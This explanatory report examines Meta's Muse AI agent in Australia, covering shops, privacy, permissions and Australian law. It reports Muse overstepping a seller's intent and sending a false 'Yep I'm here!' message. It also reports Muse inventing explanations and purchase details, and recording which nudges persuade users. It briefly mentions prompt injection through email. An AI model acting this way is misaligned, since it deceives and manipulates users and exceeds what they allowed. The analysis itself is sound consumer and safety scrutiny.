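There is no good evidence yet that Muse favours its partners, and Meta's published descriptions do not explain how it chooses between shops. Partners probably still have some advantage, because a connector lets a shop supply its current price, stock and delivery cost in a form that software handles easily. On an ordinary website, Muse has to find those facts on the page, and the delivery charge may not appear until the last step.

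For example, Kogan might offer a kettle for AU$60 with delivery, while a nearby independent shop sells the same kettle for AU$55 and mentions free collection only on a separate page. Muse could miss the collection offer, add a guess for postage and recommend Kogan. The shop would lose the sale because its information was harder to read, even though nobody had paid for or intended that result.

Several things reduce the advantage. Users can ask Muse to check a particular shop, and its browser can reach businesses that have no agreement with Meta, including some that don't want it to. Amazon asked Meta in September to remove it from Muse and said it had received no notice that the agent would access its shop (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). Shopify also gives many small retailers a route to Muse's checkout without a partnership of their own,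 so a gift shop on Shopify could be easier for Muse to buy from than Officeworks.

The shops most at risk are therefore those with neither a connector nor a common platform, especially if their websites are old or their prices out of date. A simple and fair test of the connectors' effect would be to give Muse the same hundred shopping requests with the partner connectors switched on and then off, and record how often its recommendation changed and whether the user paid more.

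Dynamic Business concluded that clear product details and accurate prices will matter more for small retailers if agents compare products for shoppers, though it noted that neither Meta nor the partners had said this. The advice is easy to follow and would help human customers too, so a shop owner loses little if agents never become important.

### What small firms make of AI

Many small firms have not adopted AI. The National AI Centre, a federal government body, publishes a monthly survey called the SME AI Pulse, run by the research company Fifth Quadrant. According to Dynamic Business, 43% of the small and medium Australian firms surveyed from December 2025 to February 2026 had adopted AI to some degree. Few had moved on to more advanced uses such as agents, the centre said.

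Among the small firms that were not planning to adopt AI, around 65% cited distrust of its decisions or a strong preference for keeping their processes under human control. If 43% of all small firms had adopted some AI, at most 57% could have had no plans to, so the firms citing these reasons made up at most about 37% of the total. The true share is probably lower, since some firms that had not adopted AI were presumably planning to.

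A Deloitte Access Economics survey of more than 1,000 smaller businesses found that about two thirds used AI, a higher share than in the other survey, but that only 5% were fully enabled to benefit from it. Dynamic Business cautions that the two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups. Both results could be right if many owners use a chatbot to write an advertisement but few have changed how their business runs.

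The owners' wish for human control is a reasonable response to agents in particular. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes agentic AI as able to plan and act without a person approving each step, which is close to what these owners say they don't want. But they were answering a question about AI inside their own firms. With Muse, the customer has the agent and the shop only receives the order, so a hardware store that has rejected AI for its own bookkeeping could sell a drill to a customer using Muse without knowing that an agent was involved.

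Neither survey measures how small firms feel about that, and the National AI Centre's figures come from at least six months before Muse existed. They do suggest that larger firms will act first. Kogan's marketing chief can arrange trials with Google and Meta in the same year, while the owner of a two-person shop who distrusts AI is unlikely to spend a weekend making her product pages easier for it to read, even if that would bring in customers.

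## The critics' case: what Australian experts warned of

While the partner businesses talk mostly about what Muse could do for their customers, Australian critics question what those customers hand over in return and whether Meta should have it. Much of the criticism would apply to any AI agent. The rest is based on Meta's record, including a dispute over a different Muse product four months before the agent arrived.

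Money was an obvious worry on launch day. Darko (2026) asked readers of *AI Can Now Be Your Personal Shopper*, an article for the Ballarat radio station 3BA, whether they would give an AI access to their wallet, then passed on Meta's assurances about payments. The ACCC has also warned about software that spends people's money. But purchases are among the few actions that Meta promises will require the user's approval. Australian critics warn more broadly about how much else people will let Muse do once they are used to it.

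### From checking an app to delegating to it

Around 1 October 2026, some seven weeks before the Australian launch, Francesco Bailo and Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney argued in The Conversation that Meta is moving people from checking an app to delegating to it. They said each job that goes well builds trust, and the agent gains access to more and more.

An Instagram user decides each time what to open and whether to reply. Meta learns from what she does there, but she still answers her own email and pays her own bills. If she delegates those jobs to Muse, Meta's software is involved in parts of her life that Facebook and Instagram never reached.

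Suppose a man in Perth starts by letting Muse read his calendar. It finds a free evening and books a haircut, so the next month he lets it read his email to keep track of deliveries. When that works too, he lets it answer routine messages. By Christmas it can use his card. He had a sensible reason for each step, but he never made an overall decision to let one piece of software read his email, write in his name and spend his money.

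Each new permission can also make the earlier ones more dangerous. For example, an instruction that an attacker hides in an email could do more harm once Muse can send messages as well as read them.

All of this could happen even if Muse works properly and Meta keeps its promises. Good safeguards might even speed the process up, because people who see fewer mistakes in the first weeks will trust the agent sooner.

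A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent gets one job in 50 wrong, and its errors are independent of one another, it will still complete 30 jobs in a row without a mistake more than half the time. So after a faultless first month, the man in Perth still knows little about Muse's rare errors, and even less about how it will handle kinds of jobs it has not yet done for him, such as disputing a bill.

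Meta's decision not to ask users constantly for approval, which its executives defended to Axios, fits Bailo and Nicholls's account fairly well. The longer someone uses Muse, the more tasks they have probably authorised and the less of its work they see.

Meta generally answers that users control what they connect. An expiring permission would interrupt the pattern, because the man in Perth would have to decide again whether he wanted Muse in his inbox. But he has to set the limit himself, and a user who is happy with Muse has little reason to look through its settings.

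Critics worry about Muse partly because it puts so much in one place. It can be reasonable to trust a helper with more over time, as people do with a good accountant. But an accountant sees the client's accounts and does not usually read their messages to friends or do their Christmas shopping as well.

Meta could test Bailo and Nicholls' prediction with figures it presumably has. It could publish how many services the average user has connected after a week and after three months, and how many people ever disconnect one.

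### Influence over the user's choices

Sixteen months before Muse launched, the University of Sydney (2025) published an article about Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The article warned that an AI that knows someone's insecurities, health concerns and personal problems could subtly steer their decisions in conversation. It also warned that the chatbot could become a tool for pushing political content.

The author said there was no evidence that anyone had used Meta AI for manipulation, only that it had the capacity. The author did not object to AI assistants as such, and treated a lack of privacy as a choice that companies make. The article's warning is about what Meta could do with a chatbot and is not a finding about the agent.

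The concern about chatbots also applies to agents, which would need less persuasion to influence a purchase. A chatbot has to persuade someone to buy the more expensive headphones, whereas Muse could leave the cheaper pair out of its comparison, and the user might approve the purchase without knowing there was an alternative. Requiring approval protects users from orders they don't want, but it offers much less protection against a poor selection.

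There is no evidence that Muse does this. It carries no ads, so Meta lacks the most obvious motive for now, though commissions on Muse's purchases would give it another.

### Warnings that apply to any agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the federal government's cyber security body, is concerned with AI agents in general. It describes agentic AI as acting without approval at each step, which only partly fits Muse, because Muse is supposed to ask before it sends an email or spends money.

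The steps Muse takes without asking still matter because the purchase the user approves depends on them. If Muse misreads a friend's email and takes the friend's shoe size to be 38 instead of 39, the user will see a request to buy shoes at the right price from a shop she knows, and she will probably approve it. If she had read the email herself, she might have caught the error earlier.

Australians who distrust Meta in particular can use a different agent. According to Darko, on the day Muse launched Google was rolling out a free update that lets its Gemini assistant shop, pay and phone businesses to make appointments. Gemini runs these tasks on a separate virtual machine for each account, much as Muse does, and connects to more than 60 apps.

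Switching to Gemini would answer an objection to Meta but do little about Bailo and Nicholls's objection to delegation, since a good month with Google's agent would also encourage people to give it more access. Google does set a strict spending cap before Gemini buys anything, which at least limits how much a wrong purchase can cost.

Accidents with other agents are only loosely relevant to Muse. The OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's files on her own Mac. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so a similar error would probably take another form, such as deleting calendar entries or email. Her experience is good evidence that a capable agent can misuse access its owner willingly gave it, but it gives little indication of how often Muse will do so.

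### The Muse Image dispute

Meta's record became an issue in Australia in July 2026, when Muse Image let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts. Objectors included the MP Allegra Spender and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a membership-based digital-rights group founded in 1994.

The group complained mainly about consent. Anyone could alter a person's likeness by tagging the account in a text request, and Meta neither asked the owner beforehand nor told them afterwards. Owners could opt out, but they had to find the setting beneath several layers of menus and turn off separate switches for posts, reels and audio. The switches looked almost the same whether on or off. Opting out also did not affect pictures people had already made.

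A wedding photographer in Darwin, for example, might keep her account public because it brings in clients. A stranger could use it to make an altered picture of her face, and she would find out only if somebody showed her. Turning off all the switches afterwards would not remove the picture. Electronic Frontiers Australia suggested making accounts private instead, which would work but would also hide her business from new customers.

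John Pane, the group's chair, called the feature "a purposefully designed breach of privacy" and predicted that Meta would blame overzealous engineers. The group also asked the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, to investigate whether the feature's possible use of facial data complied with Australia's privacy principles.

Anyone with an Instagram account could check this complaint's claims about menus and switches. The claim that Meta made them confusing on purpose is a judgement about its motives, and Meta did not concede it when it withdrew the feature within days.

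The quick withdrawal suggests that Meta responds to public pressure, but this is less reassuring about the agent. Objectors to Muse Image could show what was wrong by making a picture and posting it. An agent's mistakes happen in private inboxes and shopping accounts, so enough people would probably take longer to notice a pattern and complain. Withdrawing a feature also can't recall an email that Muse has already sent.

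The episode is evidence of how Meta sets defaults, which apply to people who never open the settings, but it has no bearing on whether Sentinel works or Muse's container is secure. Users choose most of the agent's connections themselves, a clear improvement on Muse Image, though Meta's own apps can still connect automatically.

Meta also uses conversations with Muse to train its AI models unless users opt out. David Singleton, a Meta vice-president of engineering, said the company would remove "critical personally identifying information" from the conversations of those who don't opt out, according to The Week (2026). That is a real precaution, and Meta had announced it by the day after the American launch. Still, anyone who remembers Muse Image has good reason to check both settings on the first day.

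Both products also pose a problem for people who never signed up. A stranger could use Muse Image on the Darwin photographer whether or not she used it herself. Likewise, someone who emails a friend has no say in whether the friend's agent reads the message.

### Reported failures

Most of the Australian warnings concern problems that might occur, but Reuters reported on internal Meta posts describing incidents that already had. According to the posts, Muse had accessed encrypted personal messages, given people invented information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed to be meant for someone else.

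The invented information is most relevant to Bailo and Nicholls's argument. Users trust Muse more as jobs go well, but for many jobs, Muse's own report is their only evidence of success. Suppose Muse falsely reports that it has arranged a refund for a faulty toaster. The user counts that as a success and may give it a more important job, then discovers the truth weeks later when she looks for the money.

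The misdirected chats are more worrying for privacy, because Meta gives each user a separate machine to keep people's data apart. The fault may have been outside those machines, for example in how messages travel between the agent and the app, but the loss of privacy is the same for a person whose chat reached a stranger.

These incidents show that some of the critics' fears were already more than hypothetical before Australians signed up. They do not show how often Muse fails, because a few reports could come from a tiny share of more than 10 million accounts. Reuters published its article on the day Muse launched in Australia, so the incidents must come from the earlier launches or Meta's own testing, not from Australian use.

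Some critics have gone further than asking for caution. iTnews' *Security researcher says don't install Meta's Muse AI assistant* reported advice to avoid the agent altogether because it was insecure. Following that advice would protect a user from her own agent's errors, but she would also lose any help it might have given her.

Based on Bailo and Nicholls's argument, a person who still wants to try Muse could take the narrower precaution of connecting one service, with read-only access that expires after a fortnight. When it expires, she should ask whether the next job needs more access, however well the last one went.

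## Does Muse stay within what the user has allowed?

Read-only access is a safe way to start, but many of the jobs Meta advertises need more. Muse has to message strangers to sell something and complete a checkout to buy something. Meta relies on permissions and approvals to keep the agent within limits. Critics object that people never state everything they mean when they give permission. Someone who lets an agent answer her messages has ordinary messages in mind, and she doesn't list the replies she would object to because she hasn't thought of them yet.

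### A keyboard for sale in Toronto

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026, within about ten days of Muse's Canadian launch. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying he went into it "like a guinea pig".

Robb asked Muse to handle enquiries and gave it his building's address as the pickup location. He also chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse could then send replies without asking him each time.

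Muse accepted a buyer's offer that was lower than Robb wanted, sent the address and arranged a pickup. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages, but Robb was out. At 9:27 Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. Robb said he heard about all this only late that night.

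Those times come from Muse's message to Robb, which he posted as a screenshot. An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, but the messages to the buyer also exist. EconoTimes reported that The Guardian had reviewed messages from the exchange and put the wait at about 20 minutes.

Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. Typing an instruction into a conversation may not change the standing permission, and if it doesn't, he is relying on Muse to remember the exception. Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, according to Sataua.

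### What Meta concluded

David Singleton, Meta's vice-president of engineering, contacted Robb and replied to him publicly on X. He said that when Meta looked into similar reports, it consistently found that Muse had been following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out that Singleton's reply did not explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots did not prove Muse had overstepped a permission.

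EconoTimes reported on 20 October that Meta's review later found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or invited anyone over. According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. The article gave no date for the change, so it is unclear whether the new wording was in place when Muse launched in Australia four weeks later.

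Meta and Robb can both be right. Robb had agreed to a setting that let Muse send Marketplace messages. The same permission covers confirming that a keyboard is still for sale, accepting an offer and telling a stranger where to come. Sentinel, which checks Muse's actions against what the user has allowed, therefore probably had no reason to stop any of these messages.

Meta's clearest rule didn't help Robb either, because it concerns buying. Every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Robb was selling through Marketplace messages, so neither of Meta's usual examples of a sensitive action, buying and sending email, applied. But selling a bicycle for AU$100 too little loses the user as much money as paying AU$100 too much for one.

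The reply "Yep I'm here!" is a separate problem. A clearer prompt might have led Robb to withhold his address or to approve each pickup, but permissions don't determine whether a message is true. Muse described the reply as an auto-reply, which suggests that it was sent without checking where Robb was. He would have caught it by approving every message, but that would have meant dealing with every buyer who asked if the keyboard was still available, the chore he wanted to avoid.

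Sood suggests letting an agent answer routine questions and negotiate within a price range the seller has set, while leaving decisions about the address and the visit to the seller. This would have prevented the worst of what happened to Robb that evening and still saved him most of the work.

However, narrower instructions can keep an agent from offering help the user would welcome. When Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, asked Muse to clear out his old emails, it also suggested a way to save US$50, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Lindsey had not asked for that but was delighted.

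Muse suggested an idea and let Lindsey decide, whereas it made a commitment to someone else on Robb's behalf. Meta could reasonably let Muse search and make suggestions freely but require the user's approval before it promises anything to another person. That rule would cover commitments that aren't purchases, such as a sale, a pickup or a dinner invitation.

### A belt, some private messages and a full basket

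Meta promises users more control over purchases than over anything else Muse does, but a columnist for the technology site CNET said Muse tried to charge more without authorisation. The columnist was testing Muse as a personal shopper and had let it study Instagram, Facebook and Threads data to learn the columnist's tastes. When Muse tried to buy a belt, the total at checkout was off by US$5, and Muse could not explain why. The columnist finished the purchase by hand. This account is second-hand, from 葉 (2026), *Meta AI助理Muse購物傳超收費用 潛在風險引金融界警惕*, a Chinese-language summary of foreign press reports.

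The summary omits the belt's price and the reason for the US$5 difference. Sales tax or delivery could account for it, in which case the shop added a normal charge and Muse failed to mention it in time. It could also have been an error. The columnist was watching closely because this was a test, but an ordinary shopper who had approved "a belt, about US$40" might not have noticed, and few people would chase a US$5 refund, whoever was liable for it.

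In another dispute that month, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., said Muse had read his private messages without permission. Andy Stone, who runs Meta's communications, rejected the claim. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) tested whether reading messages without permission was technically possible. He added code to his own Mac app that tried to open the file where Apple's Messages app keeps conversations. The Mac blocked the attempt because he had not granted the app Full Disk Access, a setting that lets a program open nearly all of a computer's files.

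He then tried an indirect route, using his app to control another program that did have this access. The Mac displayed a request for confirmation, which Reece thought Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse almost certainly does not read the messages without permission. His test can't rule out that Aten had granted the access earlier and forgotten. Reece conceded that it is very hard to reconstruct what went wrong.

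Reece's check is better evidence than Stone's denial because the barrier belongs to Apple, not Meta. But that barrier protects only files on a Mac. Muse does most of its work on a cloud computer, and Meta built both Muse and the barriers around it there.

Reece also noted that Muse had made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications. This is a serious weakness in an agent that works unattended. When something goes wrong, many users will first ask Muse what it did, and a confident wrong answer could lead them to change the wrong setting.

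Muse can also cause trouble without spending money or reading anything private. Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, had Muse put ten listings from The RealReal, a second-hand luxury retailer, into a basket. The site holds an item for 20 minutes, and Muse kept putting the listings back when the holds ran out, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). Other shoppers could not buy the items for hours, though Sato never intended to buy them. Meta's purchase rule did not apply because Muse bought nothing, and the shoppers it affected had not given it permission to do anything.

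Meta staff reported mixed results from testing Muse, including security concerns, according to a Reuters article carried by TechCentral. Meta did not respond to questions about the specific incidents. But Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, said in an interview that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that nobody could rule out mistakes.

### Asking too often and asking too little

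Muse could ask for approval more often to reduce any trouble caused by broad permissions, but users might then agree without reading. Meta's executives cited this habit, called approval fatigue, to Axios as a reason to ask less often. Fewer requests, however, leave more decisions to the agent, as happened when Robb chose "Allow Always" and had no further requests to review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on approval fatigue in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an AI agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

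The decline supports Meta's decision to ask less often. It is more worrying that even testers who had seen few requests let the dangerous command through about five times in six. Asking less often should make people more careful, but it would not make approval a dependable safeguard.

The results may not fully apply to Muse. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and their own projects were not at risk. A shopper asked to approve an AU$300 charge to her own card has more reason to pay attention and needs no technical knowledge to understand the request. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these approval requests with an automated check.

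Its figures from everyday use show that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests to take a single action, which could be sensible if nearly all the actions are safe. But when the agent presents a whole plan, they reject 39%. Many of those rejections are presumably about taste rather than danger, but people still seem to engage more when they can see what the agent intends to do. This suggests that a good request shows the user the overall plan.

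A request to send Marketplace messages about Robb's keyboard is like a single command, which is easy to accept even though it is hard to picture what it will lead to. A request that named the price and asked whether a buyer could come to his building at nine that night would have been more like a plan, and Robb would surely have refused it because he was going to be out.

His choice of "Allow Always" was not unusual either. Anthropic found that 62% of its programming agent's users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. Most of them write software and should understand the risk better than the average Marketplace seller. Meta should expect many Muse users to do the same, and design the permission for people who will grant it once and never review it.

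### How often it happens

These cases don't show that Muse is reckless or that it is safe, because we can't tell from them how often it oversteps. Suppose the 10 million account holders each gave Muse one job a week. If it overstepped in one job out of 100,000, there would be 100 incidents a week, more than enough for regular news coverage. If it overstepped in one job out of 100, there would be 100,000 incidents a week, but the public might still hear of only a handful, because most people don't write about a wrong delivery charge.

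Press coverage probably overrepresents cases like Robb's, because a stranger at the door is newsworthy. Small errors are underreported, since many users never notice them.

The published trials are too small to show whether Muse stays within what the user has allowed. PYMNTS gave Muse three basic errands and found that it struggled with all of them, mostly because of the work needed to connect apps, share credentials and get through a checkout. These were failures to finish a job, not cases of Muse doing more than the user had allowed. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) was impressed and recommended Muse as a first stop for people new to AI, but one good week is weak evidence about rare errors.

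A tester would need about 300 jobs without a single overstep to be reasonably confident that Muse oversteps in fewer than one job in 100. Those jobs would also have to test the user's limits, for example with a price limit that delivery charges would exceed or a buyer who asks for an address, because simple requests such as checking the weather would prove very little.

Meta's own documents don't answer this question either. Sheasha's technical account gives no error rate. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the language model, which Meta judged fit for release in its Meta AI chatbot. The report dates from April, more than four months before the agent launched, so it cannot show how often Muse exceeds its permissions in a real inbox or shop.

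Robb's case is the most useful here for showing how something goes wrong, because little of it seems to have been chance. He gave Muse an address, his permission covered a template that contained it, and Muse sent it to a buyer. Another seller with the same settings could expect a similar result. How often that happens depends less on Muse's error rate than on how many sellers choose "Allow Always". In the belt case, the US$5 is unexplained, so nobody can say whether it would happen again.

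None of these incidents involved an Australian user. But Facebook can connect to Muse automatically in Australia, so someone selling a couch there could end up with an arrangement like Robb's unless Meta has changed the prompt.

Regulators may be able to estimate how often Muse exceeds its permissions better than reporters can. Austin Knudsen, Montana's attorney general, is leading an investigation of Muse by several American states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). The investigation concerns reports that Muse exposed personal data, but Meta's internal records could also show how many users have complained that the agent did something they had not allowed, and how many of those complaints Meta attributed to a setting like Robb's.

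## Who can see the data that Muse collects?

Even when Muse stays within its permissions, it can learn a great deal about its user, because it has to read an email to summarise it. Meta earns most of its money from advertising based on what it knows about people, so it has to do more than most companies to show that it protects their privacy. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) described Meta's attempt to make privacy central to Muse as a major shift. Most of Meta's promises date from the American launch, so Australians should compare them with the terms they accept when they sign up.

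### The notes Muse keeps

Sheasha calls the user's cloud computer the "system of record" for everything she puts into Muse. Muse itself writes much of the data stored there. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found from Muse's internal instructions that every hour the agent updates notes on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The notes cover how those people met, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in a group of friends.

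Muse also reviews the day's conversations each night. It tries to infer the user's unstated goals and records which prompts work on her. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm. Meta did not dispute these findings and told Time that Muse remembers what matters so it can be helpful.

That answer is fair for some of the notes. Muse can't plan a dinner that suits a vegan friend unless it has recorded that she is vegan. The notes on nudges are harder to defend, because they could help Meta keep people using Muse whether or not they benefit.

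These notes are ordinary text files. Users can read them in Muse's file browser and can ask for a copy. Few consumer products are this open, but most users will probably never read the notes.

| Data | Where it is | Who else may have it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | With the original provider, with Muse's notes on the user's machine | The provider, and Meta for any text its language model processes | Disconnecting should stop further reading, but the notes may remain |
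| Saved Instagram posts | On Instagram, with any notes on the machine | Meta, which runs Instagram | Unsave the post and ask Muse to forget it |
| Purchases | With the shop, and in Muse's records | The shop, the payment company and the bank | Deleting Muse's copy leaves theirs |
| Conversations | On the machine | Meta, to run the model and, unless the user opts out, to train models | "Forget" may leave the original message |
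| Memories | In text files on the machine | Meta says other agents and its ad systems do not get them | Tell Muse to forget them |
| General lessons drawn from use | With Meta, after Muse removes identifying details | Meta's product teams, presumably | Unconfirmed |

Meta's launch announcement gives no time limit for keeping any of this. Meta's general privacy policy also sets no retention period for data from AI interactions, according to the *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. Muse may therefore keep its notes until users delete them.

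Asking Muse to forget something may not erase the message in which the user shared it, and according to Time, Muse is instructed not to mention this. A man in Hobart who told Muse about a gambling debt and then asked it to forget, for example, might not realise that his partner could still read about the debt in the chat.

### Whether Meta can read it

The separate machines isolate users' agents from one another, but they don't prevent Meta from accessing the data, because Meta runs them. The clearest evidence is in the launch announcement, where Meta promised a Muse Confidential VM "later this year". Meta would encrypt the whole machine, including the conversations, with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the current machines.

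Some data leaves the machine in any case, because Muse needs Meta's language model. If the user asks for a summary of a letter from her doctor, Muse presumably sends the letter to the model, which must receive the text to summarise it.

Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's earlier chatbots told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). They said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Walsh (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, alleges that Meta employed undisclosed contractors on Muse too. His essay is a polemic, and the allegation needs better support, but Meta could settle the matter by stating who may open a Muse conversation and when.

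The Confidential VM would be a real improvement if it works. Stored files are easy to encrypt, but a computer has to decrypt an email to answer it, and whoever runs an ordinary computer can inspect its memory at that moment. Some processors can block the operator's access to a running program and prove to the user's device which software is running before the device releases the decryption key.

Meta has already built a system of this kind for WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) required that no other system, including Meta's own, be able to access people's messages while an AI summarised them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm's audit before launch found several flaws that compromised the feature's privacy, and that Meta patched them all. The auditors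 concluded that such hardware is not enough on its own to protect privacy, because attackers may be able to exploit any input it fails to check.

The audit shows that Meta can build this technology and will let outsiders examine it. It also suggests caution about Muse, which is a harder case because it browses the web, runs programs and keeps data for months, whereas summarising unread messages is one short job. Meta would also have to protect the text sent from the machine to the language model, or the user's key would protect the data for only part of its route.

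The Confidential VM was not yet available on 6 October, according to Time, and its release in Australia is unconfirmed. Until the app offers a key that only the user holds, it is safest to assume that Meta can technically access everything on the machine.

### Connections the user did not choose

Meta's statement that "people choose which apps Muse connects to" is true of Gmail, but in Australia Muse connects automatically to Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts that share an Accounts Centre. Many people will have linked these accounts years ago to post the same picture in two places, without an AI agent in mind.

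A woman in Launceston who wants Muse only for restaurant bookings could therefore find it already connected to her Instagram account. She can disconnect the account, but Muse updates its notes every hour and may have added some from Instagram before she does. Removing the account from the shared Accounts Centre before signing up should prevent this.

Muse can also get data through users' phones and computers. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) described the internal posts that Reuters had seen. Muse reminded one Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

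An app can read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone. The phone then shows the text in a notification, where any app with notification access can read it. Meta replied that Android users must opt in to this access, which is not specific to Muse, and that employees use different versions from the public. Both accounts could therefore be accurate. Australians with Android phones can see which apps have notification access in their phone's settings.

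Another employee was chatting about fishing weather when Muse, unprompted, stated his balances at two banks to the cent. A member of Meta's AI team said Muse appeared to be making up such messages because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. He added that the made-up messages tended to be about uncomfortable topics such as money and security. An invented balance doesn't expose anyone's account, but it makes real leaks harder to recognise, because a user who gets an odd message can't easily tell whether Muse read something private or made it up.

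### Advertising

Meta promises that Muse does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its advertising systems. This is stricter than its rule for other products. Visualping's *Meta Publishes Upcoming Update to Privacy Policy* (2025) recorded Meta's notice that it would use people's interactions with its AIs to personalise ads from 16 December 2025. A question about running shoes may therefore lead to shoe ads if someone asks the Meta AI chatbot, but it should stay out of the ad systems if they ask Muse.

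The wording covers conversations and the machine, but not the record that a purchase leaves at the shop. Many shops that advertise on Facebook report their sales to Meta so that Meta can measure which ads worked. If a woman in Geelong has Muse buy a pram from one of these shops, Meta's ad systems could learn of the sale from the shop and show her ads for baby clothes the next week. She would probably blame Muse, and she would have no way to find out whether it was the source.

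The promise also does not restrict how Muse uses its own notes. Muse could use them to decide which pram to recommend without any data reaching the ad systems.

Meta updated its general *Privacy Policy* (2026) on 23 July with details about AI agents and personalised AI, so its promise about Muse applies alongside broader rules. Australians should check whether Muse's own terms include the promise, because it would be harder for Meta to quietly abandon it there than in an announcement.

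Australian consumer law prohibits misleading claims, which gives the promise some legal force. In 2023 the Federal Court ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay a total of AU$20 million in a case brought by the ACCC. They had promoted Onavo Protect, a free app, as a way to keep data private, without adequately disclosing that Meta would use the data for its own business. A court could therefore penalise Meta for a false statement about Muse, but the law would not stop Meta from changing the policy openly.

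### Training

Unless users opt out, Meta trains its models on their Muse conversations, though it promises to remove identifying details first. That helps, but a story can identify someone without naming them. For example, many people in a small country town could tell who was meant by "My sister called off the wedding after he lost his job at the abattoir."

Meta's opt-out covers the user's "interactions", which clearly include what the user types to Muse. It is less clear whether they include emails that Muse reads for the user, since other people wrote most of that text.

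Opting out may not stop agents from sharing general lessons either. Muse's instructions describe agents on many machines sharing what they have learned, such as when a nudge is most persuasive. Time reported that each agent must first remove names and other identifying details. A Meta spokesperson said the company uses the lessons to improve the whole product and does not pass them directly from one machine to another.

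A lesson about the best hour for reminders reveals almost nothing about any one person. But the agent that removes personal details from these lessons also reported a false bank balance to a man, so an outside check on a sample of the lessons would be worthwhile.

### People who never signed up

The problem also affects people who message someone with an AI agent, such as the employee's sister. She chose an encrypted app, but her message still reached the recipient's agent. Krištopaitytė wrote that people in this position have no way to opt out.

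Meta describes what Muse knows about other people as information that the user has chosen to share, but users don't choose it message by message. Someone who connects her inbox to keep track of deliveries also shares years of emails from friends, presumably including attached photographs. Her friends can ask her to disconnect the inbox or have Muse forget them, but only if they know she uses Muse.

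### What Australian law requires

The main law is the Privacy Act 1988, which covers foreign companies that carry on business in Australia. It does not cover people handling information for their own personal, family or household affairs. If a man emails a friend about his depression and her Muse reads the email, she has not broken the Act, so any claim under it would have to be against Meta.

Health information is "sensitive" under the Act, and an organisation generally needs the person's consent to collect it. The man did not give Meta his consent. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, published guidance on commercial AI products in October 2024 that treats information an AI system infers about someone as information collected. A note on his mood in the friend's dossier might therefore count as collected health information.

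Meta could argue that the note belongs to the friend and sits on her machine. But under the Act, an organisation holds information if it possesses or controls the record, and Meta runs the machine and can technically open it. Meta's argument would be stronger with a Confidential VM, because it would then control a record that it couldn't read. The question appears to be untested.

The Act also limits when an organisation that collected information for one purpose may use it for another. The organisation generally needs the person's consent, unless the new purpose is related to the first and the person would reasonably expect it. Meta can argue that people expect an AI company to learn from conversations, and that they could have opted out. That argument is weaker for the man in Newcastle, because he had no setting to change.

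The same guidance advised organisations not to put personal information, especially sensitive information, into publicly available generative AI tools. It predates Muse by almost two years and does not cover private use, but a physiotherapist who gave Muse access to her patients' emails would be going directly against it. Many businesses with a turnover of AU$3 million or less are exempt from the Act, but private health providers are not.

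Under the overseas rule, an organisation that discloses personal information to a recipient abroad must usually take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient follows Australian privacy principles, and can be liable if it doesn't. The rule doesn't apply when a company stores the information on its own foreign servers, because it hasn't disclosed the information to anyone. If Australians contract with Meta's American parent, as they do for Facebook, the rule may matter only when Meta passes the data on, for instance to a contractor. The rest of the Act would still apply to Meta.

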